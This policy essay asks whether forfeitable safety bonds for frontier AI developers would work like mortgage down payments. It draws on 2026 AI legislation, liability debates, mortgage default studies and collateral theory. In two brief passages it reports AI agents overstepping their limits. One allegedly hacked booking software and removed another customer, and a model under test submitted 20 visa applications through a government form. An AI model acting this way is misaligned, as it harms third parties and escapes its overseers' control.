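# Forfeitable Safety Bonds for Frontier AI Developers and the Mortgage Down Payment

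## What is being compared, and the argument in six premises

A safety bond is money, or a guarantee of money, that an AI developer would post in advance and forfeit, in whole or in part, if its system caused a defined serious harm. It would apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The bond resembles a down payment on a house because both require a party to put some of its own money at stake before exposing others to a risk. How far the resemblance goes depends on what a down payment is, which many people misunderstand.

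### The mortgage and the bond

A mortgage is a loan for buying a house, with the house as collateral. Collateral is an asset that the creditor may take and sell if the borrower does not meet the obligation. A borrower defaults by breaking the terms of the loan, usually by missing monthly payments. The lender can then foreclose, which means taking the house through a legal process and selling it to recover as much of the debt as it can.

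Lenders usually want the buyer to cover part of the price. Suppose a buyer makes an $80,000 down payment on a $400,000 house and borrows the other $320,000. The loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan divided by the value of the house, is 80%.

The $80,000 down payment goes to the seller along with the borrowed $320,000, so the lender holds no deposit that it could keep if the borrower stopped paying. Instead, the lender has a claim for $320,000 on a house worth $400,000. The $80,000 difference is the equity cushion, which absorbs losses before the lender does. If the house falls in value to $350,000, the cushion shrinks to $30,000, although the buyer's down payment hasn't changed. The cushion grows if prices rise or the borrower pays down the loan. The lender's protection therefore depends on the housing market as well as on what the buyer paid.

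A safety bond would be a sum set aside. A developer might place cash in an account it cannot touch, or buy a surety bond, which is a third party's promise to pay if the developer fails in its duty. The third party then seeks repayment from the developer. The safety bond's terms would name a trigger, which is the event that causes the money to be released or forfeited. The closest household equivalent is a tenant's security deposit. Regulators in other industries use the term financial assurance for any legally required proof that a firm can pay for future harm or clean-up, such as a bond, an insurance policy or a trust fund. A catastrophe bond is a different instrument, in which outside investors lose their money if a disaster occurs.

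The two arrangements also protect different people. A mortgage lender chose to make the loan, set the interest rate and could have the house inspected. Most of the people a safety bond would protect have no contract with the developer, and some may never have used its product. A government would have to demand the bond on their behalf.

### What US law asks of developers now

Three states have passed laws aimed specifically at frontier developers: California with SB 53, New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315. The laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's comparison, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank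 CSIS, identifies the same priorities in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and in international approaches. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1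 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

These penalties apply when a developer fails to publish, to report, to be truthful or to follow its own framework. The act does not tie them to the damage a model does, and it gives victims no new right to sue. Large developers must also pay a share of the office's running costs. This is the only payment they owe even if nothing goes wrong, and none of it is set aside for victims.

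A similar federal bill reached the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes annual audits for large developers and, for the very largest, continuing assessment by licensed outside verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Daily fines could reach $1 million per violation for most breaches and $10 million for defying an emergency order. A developer that ignored a provisional order for its full 45 days could owe $450 million on a single violation. That is a large sum even for a frontier developer, but the government would have to collect it afterwards.

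The bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The summary does not list financial security among these subjects, so a state might still be able to require a bond.

### Lawsuits, and the administration's preference for them

Victims can also sue under ordinary law. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* counts a dozen lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's ChatGPT contributed to wrongful death, mental distress and other harms. A central dispute is which standard courts should apply. Under negligence, the plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions, while under strict liability the company pays for the harm however careful it was. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers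 under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove fault in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards while norms of reasonable practice are still forming.

It can also be hard to say who should pay. Axios describes an Australian case in which someone asked an AI agent to get them into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer. The user, the company that deployed the agent and the company that trained the model could each be partly to blame. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, is less pessimistic about proving fault. If a self-driving car runs a red light, Lior argues, a court can infer fault from that alone, without examining the software.

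Several proposals in Congress would make such suits easier to win:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable, in civil and criminal law, for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported.
- Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. It would reach even developers that took reasonable care.
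- The AI LEAD Act would let individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general sue in federal court over harm from AI systems. The summary of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* presents this liability as an incentive for safe design, and the bill prescribes no particular safety steps.

The Trump administration has said it prefers liability to new rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the government would not relieve AI companies of liability and that they could slow down whenever they wished (reported in Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). The same month, he told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, also argues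 that existing liability law would work better than new rules (reported in Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

Legal experts doubt that existing law is adequate. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. Stanciuc also reported a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might leave nobody liable.

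The administration's enforcement has been uneven. On October 9, its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents and repair the harm. Anthropic had just revealed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department web form. The task force named no penalty for companies that fail to comply, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

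Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, reported that the task force changed its approach in November and recommended that agencies ease their liability policies so that companies would disclose more. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a weaker source because it is a software vendor's news post, describes this as a 12-month limit on regulatory liability. If that is right, the change affects what agencies may do to a company but not private lawsuits.

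### No duty to post security

As of early December 2026, no enacted US law or pending bill appears to require a frontier developer to post a bond, buy insurance or provide any other financial assurance. The RAISE Act and the official summary of the FRONTIER Act list developers' duties, and neither includes financial security. Accounts of the California and Illinois laws describe frameworks, reports and audits. The evidence on the liability bills is weaker, because it is mostly news coverage of who could sue whom, and a short news story can easily leave out a clause. But even the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, has no bond or insurance requirement.

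This matters because a court can award victims any amount, but they can collect only what the company has. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages it might cause, and such a firm has reason to be partly indifferent to how large the harm is. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, argues that courts are also slow and ill-equipped for these cases, and that most end in settlements negotiated by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong. Dattani proposes a mutual insurer funded by its members, with frontier companies' money at risk. A safety bond addresses the same weakness more simply by having the developer hand over the money, or secure a guarantee of it, before anyone knows whether there will be a claim.

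### The six premises

The argument is roughly that a mortgage down payment covers some of the lender's potential loss, gives the borrower a reason to be careful and turns away people who cannot afford the house. A bond would do the same for the public when a company builds a dangerous AI system. This conclusion follows only if six things the argument assumes about mortgages are also true of frontier AI.

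1. **It is possible to value the loss in advance.** A mortgage lender knows how much it has lent. A regulator would need some comparable figure for the harm from an AI system in order to set the size of the bond.

2. **The security keeps its value when someone has to draw on it.** The house must still be worth enough on the day of the foreclosure sale, and the bond must still be good on the day after the disaster. Finance has a term for the opposite case, wrong-way risk, in which security loses value in the same event that makes it needed.

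3. **The party that controls the risk loses its own money first.** The homeowner decides whether to keep paying and whether to fix the roof, and the homeowner's equity goes before the lender's money does. A developer decides how to train, test and release a model, so the developer's money would have to go first.

4. **That prospect changes its conduct.** Borrowers with savings at stake try harder to keep the house. Developers with a bond at stake would test more thoroughly, or delay a release.

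5. **The ability to raise the stake separates sound parties from unsound ones.** A buyer who has saved a down payment has given the lender some evidence of reliability. A developer that can raise a bond would give the public similar evidence about itself.

6. **Default is easy to establish, and the creditor can seize the security promptly.** Missed payments show up in the lender's own records, and the law provides a route from there to the house. A bond would need a trigger about as clear and a payout about as direct.

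Which of the six premises a bond needs depends on its purpose. Compensating victims in full requires a good estimate of the damage, security that holds its value and a trigger that works. Deterrence can tolerate a poor estimate, because a company may dislike losing $500 million whether the damage comes to $1 billion or $100 billion, but the people who make the decisions must bear that loss and expect the trigger to work. Screening out unsound developers depends mainly on the fifth premise, and it would happen when the money was due, before the model had harmed anyone.

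## How a down payment protects a mortgage lender

A down payment protects the lender by reducing the loss when a borrower defaults and by making default less likely. The reduction in loss can be calculated with arithmetic, but the effect on default depends on how people behave when money is short or house prices fall. Economists studied this behavior closely after the US housing crash of 2007 to 2010.

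### The lender's loss on a default

If a foreclosure sale brings in less than the borrower owes, the lender bears the difference:

Lender's loss = max(0, debt − net sale proceeds)

Net sale proceeds are the sale price minus the costs of selling. The "max" sets the loss at zero when the proceeds exceed the debt, because the lender has no right to keep the surplus.

If prices fall by 15% before the borrower has repaid any of the loan, the $400,000 house sells for $340,000. Selling it costs 10% of that price, leaving the lender with $306,000. The lender loses $14,000 if the buyer put 20% down and owes $320,000, but $74,000 if the buyer put 5% down and owes $380,000.

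| Fall in price | Sale price | Net proceeds | Loss with 20% down | Loss with 5% down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | $360,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| 15% | $340,000 | $306,000 | $14,000 | $74,000 |
| 30% | $280,000 | $252,000 | $68,000 | $128,000 |

The buyer with the larger down payment paid $60,000 more at the start, and the lender's loss is $60,000 smaller after either fall in price. But selling costs would use up $40,000 of the $80,000 cushion even if prices had not moved, so the lender begins to lose money once prices have fallen by about 11%.

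Actual foreclosures can be worse than this. Owners who expect to lose a house have little reason to maintain it, and the lender is often the only bidder at the sale. *Recourse and Residential Mortgage Default* (Ghent and Kudlyak, 2010) cites an estimate that foreclosure lowers a home's value by about 28%. At that discount, the $400,000 house would sell for $288,000 even in a steady market, and the lender would lose about $61,000 despite the 20% down payment. Unpaid interest also adds to the debt while the lender waits. Borrowers could probably stay in their homes for at least 8 to 12 months after they stopped paying, according to *The Depth of Negative Equity and Mortgage Default Decisions* (Bhutta, Dokko and Shan, 2010).

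### How equity makes default less likely

Before anyone has defaulted, the lender cares about the expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the loss if default happens. Equity lowers the probability because an owner who cannot keep up with the payments may be able to sell the home and repay the loan.

Suppose an owner loses a job after prices have fallen by 5%. The house would sell for $380,000 and bring in $342,000 after selling costs. An owner who borrowed $320,000 can sell, repay the lender and keep $22,000. An owner who borrowed $380,000 would need another $38,000 to sell. Some people do pay such a shortfall themselves. Brueckner, Conklin and colleagues (2024), in *Default Costs and Repayment of Underwater Mortgages*, argue that this makes financial sense when the shortfall is smaller than the cost of defaulting, which includes damaged credit and possibly guilt.

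Default rates do rise as equity shrinks. Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, report the following rates for JPMorgan Chase mortgages in 2011, the year US house prices reached their lowest point:

- 1.2% for borrowers with a loan-to-value ratio of 80% or less
- 3.2% for those between 80% and 100%
- 8.7% for those above 100%, who owed more than the house was worth

Borrowers in the last group have negative equity (they are "underwater"). The ratios use the house's 2011 value, so they reflect falling prices as well as small down payments. Underwater borrowers were also more likely to lose income, so equity does not explain the whole difference.

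Borrowers with equity can still default. Of the roughly 139,000 defaulters whose incomes Ganong and Noel examined, about 87,000 still had equity in their homes. Selling a house takes time, and people who have just lost a job often cannot borrow against it. The study counts three missed monthly payments as a default, and most of these borrowers did not lose their homes to foreclosure.

### Why borrowers stop paying

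Economists have three main theories of mortgage default. In a strategic default, the borrower can still afford the payments but stops making them because the house is worth less than the debt. In a cash-flow default, a life event such as unemployment, illness or divorce leaves the borrower unable to pay. In a double-trigger default, the borrower stops paying only because the house is worth less than the debt and such a life event has also occurred. Strategic default matters most for the comparison with a safety bond because the borrower responds only to what they stand to gain or lose.

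The three are difficult to tell apart because mortgage records do not show whether a borrower has lost a job or fallen ill. Ganong and Noel linked the records of 3.2 million Chase mortgages to the borrowers' checking accounts, which showed monthly income. Their comparison group was borrowers who defaulted while they still had equity. Negative equity could not have caused those defaults, so Ganong and Noel assumed that life events did. The drop in this group's income before default shows what a default caused by a life event looks like in bank records.

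The researchers measured the drop as a share of the monthly mortgage payment. Compared with about a year earlier, the income of defaulters with equity had fallen by 92.8% of a payment. For underwater defaulters the figure was 87.1%, and for underwater borrowers as a whole, most of whom kept paying, it was 0.9%. If negative equity alone explained the underwater defaults, the defaulters' incomes should have changed about as little as everyone else's. Instead they had fallen almost as far as the incomes of defaulters with equity:

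(87.1 − 0.9) ÷ (92.8 − 0.9) ≈ 94%

On this estimate, a life event was necessary for 94% of underwater defaults, and the other 6% were strategic. Ganong and Noel then used regional differences in house-price swings to estimate that 30% of underwater defaults would not have happened without negative equity. Subtracting the 6% that were strategic leaves 24% that were double-trigger. The remaining 70% were cash-flow defaults, which would have happened even if the borrower had had equity.

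Earlier studies put the strategic share between 30% and 70%. Ganong and Noel attribute most of the gap to poor measurement of life events. For example, researchers who had only a region's unemployment rate would miss many individual job losses and could mistake the resulting defaults for strategic ones. Even bank records are noisy. About a third of the defaulters with equity showed a rise in income, perhaps because they had received severance pay or emptied a retirement account.

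The 6% figure depends on a broad definition of "life event", which in this study means anything other than negative equity that leads a borrower to default. That includes missing payments to qualify for easier loan terms, so some of the other 94% may also have defaulted deliberately. The study does show that few people defaulted only because they were underwater.

Bhutta, Dokko and Shan (2017), in *Consumer Ruthlessness and Mortgage Default during the 2007 to 2009 Housing Bust*, studied how far a mortgage debt must exceed the home's value before borrowers choose to walk away. They used more than 125,000 home loans from 2006 in Arizona, California, Florida and Nevada. These were nonprime loans, a riskier category that includes borrowers with low credit scores or undocumented income, and none of the buyers had put any money down. They estimated that the median borrower would not walk away by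 choice until the debt was 74% larger than the value of the house, which is $348,000 on a $200,000 house.

A standard financial model, in which owners care only about their wealth and default costs them nothing extra, predicts default once the debt is about 20% larger than the house's value. Owners in the model wait until then because prices might recover, and defaulting would give up the chance to benefit. Bhutta and colleagues argue that emotional and behavioral factors explain much of owners' reluctance to default beyond what the model predicts. In a survey cited in their 2010 paper, about 80% of respondents thought it morally wrong to default.

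Despite that reluctance, 78% of the borrowers in the 2010 version of the research had defaulted by September 2009. Bhutta and colleagues attributed about four-fifths of the defaults to a loss of income combined with negative equity. But when the debt exceeded the house's value by more than 50%, about half of the defaults resulted from negative equity alone.

This is much more strategic default than Ganong and Noel found, even among deeply underwater borrowers. Their later study is probably the better guide to the overall share, because Bhutta and colleagues had to infer income shocks partly from county unemployment and credit card delinquency rates. But only 0.5% of the defaulters in Ganong and Noel's study owed more than twice what their house was worth, and the estimated strategic share in that small group was 11% to 13%.

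### Where lenders can pursue other assets

The loss formula assumes that the lender can collect only from the house. In most US states, the lender can also ask a court for a deficiency judgment, which lets it pursue the borrower's other assets or wages for the remaining debt. Lawyers call this recourse. If the lender recovers R through recourse, its loss falls to max(0, debt − net sale proceeds − R).

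The Atlanta Fed's *Did Nonrecourse Mortgages Cause the Mortgage Crisis?* (2010) recounts that some prominent economists blamed non-recourse lending for the many foreclosures during the crash. Ghent and Kudlyak tested the claim by comparing states. They classified 11 states as non-recourse, including California and Arizona, either because the law forbids deficiency judgments on most home loans or because obstacles make them impractical. In North Carolina, the classification covered only loans for buying a home. Their sample had about 2.9 million loans and 43,353 defaults.

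Recourse made a difference when a borrower was likely to be underwater. Ghent and Kudlyak (2011) report that, at the average risk of negative equity among loans that defaulted, borrowers in non-recourse states were 30% more likely to default than those in recourse states. For homes appraised at $500,000 to $750,000, they were twice as likely. An earlier version of the paper, from 2010, found no difference for homes below $200,000. This is probably because owners of expensive homes have more for a lender to collect. The threat of a lawsuit may be enough to persuade a borrower to keep paying or to hand over the house voluntarily.

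This is the best evidence here that money at stake affects whether people default, but other researchers disagree about the role of recourse. Ganong and Noel found no more strategic default in non-recourse states than elsewhere. They cite earlier research which found that deficiency judgments were extremely rare even where the law allowed them, and that borrowers in both kinds of state thought lenders equally likely to seek one. Bhutta and colleagues also concluded that recourse was not the main reason people kept paying. Differences in home values may explain part of the disagreement. Ghent and Kudlyak found the largest effects among homes appraised at $300,000 to $750,000 when the loan began. The average underwater defaulter in Ganong and Noel's data had a house worth about $222,000, although that was after prices had fallen.

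### How much work the fear of forfeiture does

Default studies give only limited support to the common assumption that a down payment works mainly because the borrower is afraid of losing it. An underwater owner has already lost the down payment, at least on paper. If fear of losing it were the main reason borrowers kept paying, many should stop soon after their equity disappears. Most underwater borrowers kept paying until they had problems with their income, and many owners who still had equity also defaulted when they had such problems.

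The fear of losing equity may still have an effect. These studies concentrate on people who had no equity left, so they do not show how hard an owner with $80,000 at stake will try to keep up the payments. The double-trigger defaults would not have happened if the borrowers had still had equity. Some of those borrowers might have cut other spending to protect it, while others would have sold the house. Ganong and Noel's figures do not distinguish between these two responses.

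A homeowner in trouble can often sell the house and repay the lender before the lender loses anything, but a developer whose system has already caused serious harm can't prevent the loss this way. A safety bond would therefore have to rely more on deterrence, for which the mortgage comparison offers weaker evidence. However, most mortgage defaults begin with an event the owner did not choose, whereas a company chooses how much to test a model and when to release it. Evidence about firms that can cause accidents is a better test of whether a bond would make developers more careful.

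A bond that released a developer from further claims would resemble a non-recourse loan, because the developer could lose no more than the bond, however large the harm. Keeping the developer liable for harm exceeding the bond would preserve some further deterrence, provided the company had other assets to lose.

### Why 20% is a convention

A lender who wanted full protection against a 30% fall in prices and 10% selling costs would need the buyer to put down 37%. The 20% figure doesn't follow from the loss formula. In the United States, much of its importance comes from the rules for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders.

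Fannie Mae's charter, in the U.S. Code, bars it from buying an ordinary home loan that exceeds 80% of the property's value unless an approved insurer covers the part above 80%, the lender keeps at least a 10% share of the loan, or the lender agrees to buy the loan back if it defaults. Freddie Mac's charter has the same rule (U.S. Code, 2004). Buyers with less than 20% to put down can therefore still get a mortgage that these companies will buy, usually with mortgage insurance, which pays the lender part of its loss.

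The amount of insurance varies with the size of the loan. For a loan between 90% and 95% of the home's value, the minimum coverage under the charter is 16% of the loan, according to the mortgage insurer Essent's *Coverage Requirements*. On the $380,000 loan in the earlier example, that is $60,800, which reduces the lender's exposure to $319,200, almost the same as with 20% down.

Under Fannie Mae's *Mortgage Insurance Coverage Requirements* (2019), standard coverage on such a loan is 30% if the term is longer than 20 years, and a lender that chooses less must pay an additional charge. If the insurer pays losses up to 30% of the loan, it would cover as much as $114,000. After a 30% fall in prices, the lender would then lose $14,000 of the $128,000 shortfall, compared with $68,000 on an uninsured loan with 20% down. A smaller down payment therefore doesn't have to leave the lender less protected,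 but the protection is still partial and comes from the insurer's money instead of the borrower's.

US regulators reconsidered the 20% figure when they wrote new rules for mortgage securities after the crash. A company creates these securities by bundling loans and selling investors the right to the payments. If it passes on all the risk, it has less reason to care whether the loans are sound. Six agencies therefore required these companies to keep at least 5% of the credit risk and restricted them from hedging or transferring it, according to the FDIC's *Six Federal Agencies Jointly Approve Final Risk Retention Rule* (2014). This requirement is closer to a safety bond than a down payment is, because regulators impose it on a business to protect other people from that business's decisions.

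Congress had exempted securities made up entirely of "qualified residential mortgages" and left the agencies to define the term. In 2011 they proposed a definition that included a 20% down payment. Lenders could still have made loans with smaller down payments, but securities containing those loans would have fallen under the 5% rule. Most commenters objected that the definition would make it harder for first-time buyers and people with low or moderate incomes to get loans. The Securities and Exchange Commission reportedly held out for a down payment requirement before giving way (Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Reportedly Relents on Downpayment, QM Reciprocity in Risk-Retention Rule*, 2014). The final rule had no minimum down payment (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Ballard Spahr Discusses Risk Retention Rules*, 2014).

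In the Federal Register (2014), the agencies accepted that the loan-to-value ratio is a significant factor in the probability of default, but judged that the possible harm to people's access to credit outweighed the benefit of requiring a down payment. They relied instead on a definition that generally required lenders to verify income and debts, limited total debt payments to 43% of the borrower's income, and excluded features such as interest-only payments. Some commenters argued that investors needed the protection of an equity requirement.

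The same rule kept equity requirements for other loans. To qualify for an exemption, a car loan needed a down payment of at least 10% of the price, plus taxes and fees, and a commercial property loan generally needed at least 30% equity. In both cases the agencies argued that equity gives borrowers an incentive to repay. They made an exception for housing because they worried about the effects on home buyers and the wider economy. Anyone setting the size of a safety bond would face a similar choice, because a larger bond would protect the public better but keep more developers out of the market.

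### When all house prices fall together

A lender with many mortgages can normally absorb a few bad ones. Suppose it has made 1,000 loans of $320,000, each on a $400,000 house, and prices then fall by 30% in a town with 100 of the houses. The loan-to-value ratio there rises to 114%. At the 2011 default rate for underwater borrowers, about nine of the 100 would default. If every default ended in a sale, the lender would lose $68,000 on each, or roughly $600,000 in total. It would lose nothing where prices held steady, because a sale would still bring in $360,000.

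If house prices fall by 30% everywhere, 87 of the 1,000 borrowers default and the lender loses about $5.9 million. These figures overstate the losses, since many people who miss three payments keep their homes. But lending to more people still gives little protection against a national fall in prices, because such a fall reduces every borrower's equity at once.

Between 2007 and 2010, about one in four US mortgage borrowers ended up owing more than their homes were worth, according to Ganong and Noel. In the four states that Bhutta and colleagues studied, house prices in the median ZIP code fell by more than 40% between January 2006 and June 2009. A median-priced home in Palmdale, California, bought for about $375,000 in 2006, would have been worth less than $200,000 within three years. With selling costs of 10%, a lender would have needed a down payment of at least 52% to avoid a loss on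 that house.

The crash also made default more likely, because unemployment rose while house prices were falling. More people lost the income they needed to make their payments, and fewer of them could sell for enough to repay the loan. *Default Option Exercise over the Financial Crisis and beyond* reports that borrowers also became more likely to default at any given level of negative equity. In the study's simulations, this change alone doubled the number of defaults. Local unemployment shocks strongly predicted the change.

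This is a case of wrong-way risk, because the fall in house prices increased defaults and reduced the value of the collateral at the same time. A safety bond could have the same problem if it were backed by the developer's own shares instead of cash, since a disaster serious enough to trigger the bond would probably also make the share price collapse.

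## What a down payment shows about the borrower, and what a developer's capital shows

A down payment also gives the lender information. Lenders can check income and credit history, but borrowers usually know more about their own prospects, and the amount they are willing to put at risk may reveal some of what they know. The fifth premise assumes that a safety bond would sort AI developers in a similar way. The second premise, that the security keeps its value, depends on which assets a developer pledges.

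### Why safer borrowers find collateral cheaper

Economists worked out the theory mainly for business loans, where a lender often cannot tell safe borrowers from risky ones. Bester (1985), in *Screening vs. rationing in credit markets with imperfect information*, showed that a lender could separate them by offering two contracts, one with a low interest rate that requires collateral and one with a higher rate that requires little or none. A borrower who expects to default also expects to lose the collateral, and so finds the first contract expensive.

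Suppose two firms each want to borrow $100,000 for a year. The lender offers 15% interest with no collateral, or 8% with $50,000 of collateral. A firm that chooses the second contract saves $7,000 in interest if it repays and loses the $50,000 of collateral if it defaults.

| | Safe firm | Risky firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of default | 2% | 20% |
| Expected interest saved by posting collateral | $6,860 | $5,600 |
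| Expected loss of collateral | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Cheaper contract | With collateral | Without collateral |

Posting collateral pays when (1 − p) × S is greater than p × C, where p is the chance of default, S is the interest saved and C is the collateral. This means p must be less than S ÷ (S + C), which is about 12% here. The lender doesn't need to know any firm's risk, because firms that estimate their own risk at below 12% will choose to post collateral.

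There is some evidence that this works. Capra (2009), in *Moral hazard and credit screening*, found in an experiment that the right combinations of collateral and interest separated borrowers by risk. Arca, Atzeni and Deidda, in *Asset Exemption in Entrepreneurs’ Bankruptcy and the Informative Role of Collateral*, studied US entrepreneurs, who can keep some of their assets in bankruptcy unless they have pledged them. An entrepreneur who is unlikely to go bankrupt has less to lose by giving up that protection. Data from a survey of small businesses supported their prediction that pledging collateral improves a borrower's access to credit more where the law protects more assets.

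In these models the borrower chooses between contracts. A law requiring $500 million from every frontier developer would offer no such choice, so paying would show only that a developer was able and willing to pay. A regulator could create a choice, for example between a large bond with routine audits and a small bond with government approval before each release. A developer confident in its safety work should then prefer the large bond.

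Besanko and Thakor (1987), in *Collateral and Rationing*, found that collateral sorts borrowers when banks compete, but that a monopoly bank never uses it. A regulator would also be the only source of permission to operate, but it would aim to prevent harm rather than maximize profit, so the result does not carry over directly.

A more serious problem is that the theory assumes borrowers know their own risk. A developer that estimated its chance of causing a disaster at 0.1% a year, when it was really 2%, would choose the large bond as readily as a safe developer would.

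### How a higher requirement can drive off cautious borrowers

Raising the collateral requirement can also leave a lender with riskier borrowers. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, tried to explain why banks turn applicants away instead of charging higher interest or demanding more collateral. In their model, people become more willing to take risks as they grow wealthier, and the bank can't see an applicant's wealth or which project the applicant will choose.

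A higher requirement then has two opposing effects. Borrowers who stay choose safer projects because they have more to lose. But the least wealthy borrowers drop out, and they would have chosen the safest projects. Stiglitz and Weiss showed that the second effect can outweigh the first, so that beyond some point requiring more collateral lowers the bank's return. They also gave a simpler reason to expect this, which is that some people are wealthy because their past gambles succeeded, while more cautious people have less to pledge.

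Similarly, an AI developer that had raised billions of dollars by promising to move fastest might find a large bond easier to pay than a slower, more careful rival would. The link between wealth and boldness may be weaker for companies, because the model describes individuals risking their own wealth, while a large company's shareholders can spread their money over many investments. But a higher bond would still favor developers that can raise money, and a reckless company may be very good at that.

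### When the seller supplied the down payment

US housing policy offers a test of what happens when someone else supplies the stake. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures lenders against default, mainly on loans to people with little savings. In the early 2000s it required buyers to contribute 3% of the price. A relative, an employer, a government agency or a charity could give them the money, but the seller could not.

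In *Treatment of Seller-Funded Downpayment Assistance in FHA-Insured Home Loans*, Foote (2009) describes how several nonprofits worked around this rule. A nonprofit gave the buyer the down payment. After the sale, the seller donated the same amount, plus a fee, to the nonprofit. Technically, the donation paid for a future buyer's gift.

The seller had a reason to raise the price to recover the donation. Take a house worth $200,000. A buyer whose parents provide 3% puts down $6,000 and borrows $194,000, which is 97% of the home's value. If the seller instead funds the 3% and raises the price to $206,000, the down payment is $6,180 and the loan is $199,820. The buyer has made the required down payment but has only $180 of equity.

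The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Mortgage Financing* (2005) that seller-funded nonprofits helped with about 30% of the home-purchase loans that FHA insured in 2004, up from about 6% in 2000. Homes bought with this help sold for about 2% to 3% more than comparable homes bought without assistance.

GAO then compared how loans from 2000 to 2002 had performed by June 2005. One sample had just over 5,000 loans from across the country, and another had 1,000 from each of three metropolitan areas: Atlanta, Indianapolis and Salt Lake City. Every loan was for more than 95% of the home's value. A claim in the table means FHA had to pay out on its insurance.

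| Source of down payment | At least 90 days late | Led to a claim | Extra risk of a claim, national sample | Extra risk of a claim, three metropolitan areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, without assistance | 8–12% | 3–6% | – | – |
| Relatives, governments and others | 11–16% | 5–10% | 49% | 45% |
| Nonprofits funded by sellers | 22–28% | 6–18% | 76% | 166% |

The last two columns compare assisted loans with similar unassisted ones, after adjusting for other influences on default. The 76% increase is large. GAO calculated that a borrower's credit score would have to be about 60 points lower to have the same effect.

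Part of the problem was that buyers had less equity. GAO estimated that a 3% increase in price would raise claims by 16%. In the national sample, the risk of a claim was about 18% higher with seller-funded help than with other help (1.76 ÷ 1.49), so inflated prices could explain most of that difference. They could explain much less of the gap in the three metropolitan areas. House prices had risen more slowly there, so struggling owners had less equity and found it harder to pay off their loans by selling.

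The 49% figure is better evidence about what a stake shows. Parents and government agencies had no donation to recover through the sale price, so their gifts gave the buyer real equity. Yet loans with these gifts led to more claims than similar loans to buyers who paid the down payment themselves. Saving $6,000 may show that a household can live within its income, and people may work harder to protect money they saved. Buyers who needed help may also have had less to fall back on. GAO's figures cannot separate these explanations, but they support the idea that a stake supplied by others is a weaker signal.

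The practice continued for about a decade after the government first objected to it. Foote recounts that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which oversees FHA, tried to stop counting gifts from Nehemiah, the largest of the nonprofits. Nehemiah sued, and a 1998 settlement let it continue. In 2006 the Internal Revenue Service ruled that organizations running such "circular-financing arrangements" did not qualify as tax-exempt charities.

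Congress finally banned the practice in 2008. It raised the buyer's minimum contribution to 3.5% and barred the seller, or anyone else who gains financially from the sale, from providing or reimbursing any of it. By then FHA had insured many of the loans, and four years later the housing secretary told the Senate that they would cost the insurance fund a projected $15 billion (Donovan (2012), in *Written Testimony of Secretary Shaun Donovan*).

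Congress banned down payment assistance only from people who profit from the sale, so buyers don't have to use their own savings. HUD's *Financial Status of the FHA Mutual Mortgage Insurance Fund FY 2025* shows that about 42% of FHA purchase loans that year involved down payment assistance, with family members helping on 23% and governments on 18%.

A safety bond would need a similar rule. A chip maker or cloud provider might post the bond for a developer that is a major customer, then recover the money by charging the developer more. The developer would appear to have an independent backer, but the backer's main interest would be selling more computing power.

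### What raising a bond would show about a developer

Unlike home sellers, investors who put up a developer's bond would lose the money if the system caused a disaster, so they would have some reason to ask about safety. How much they cared would depend on the size of the bond.

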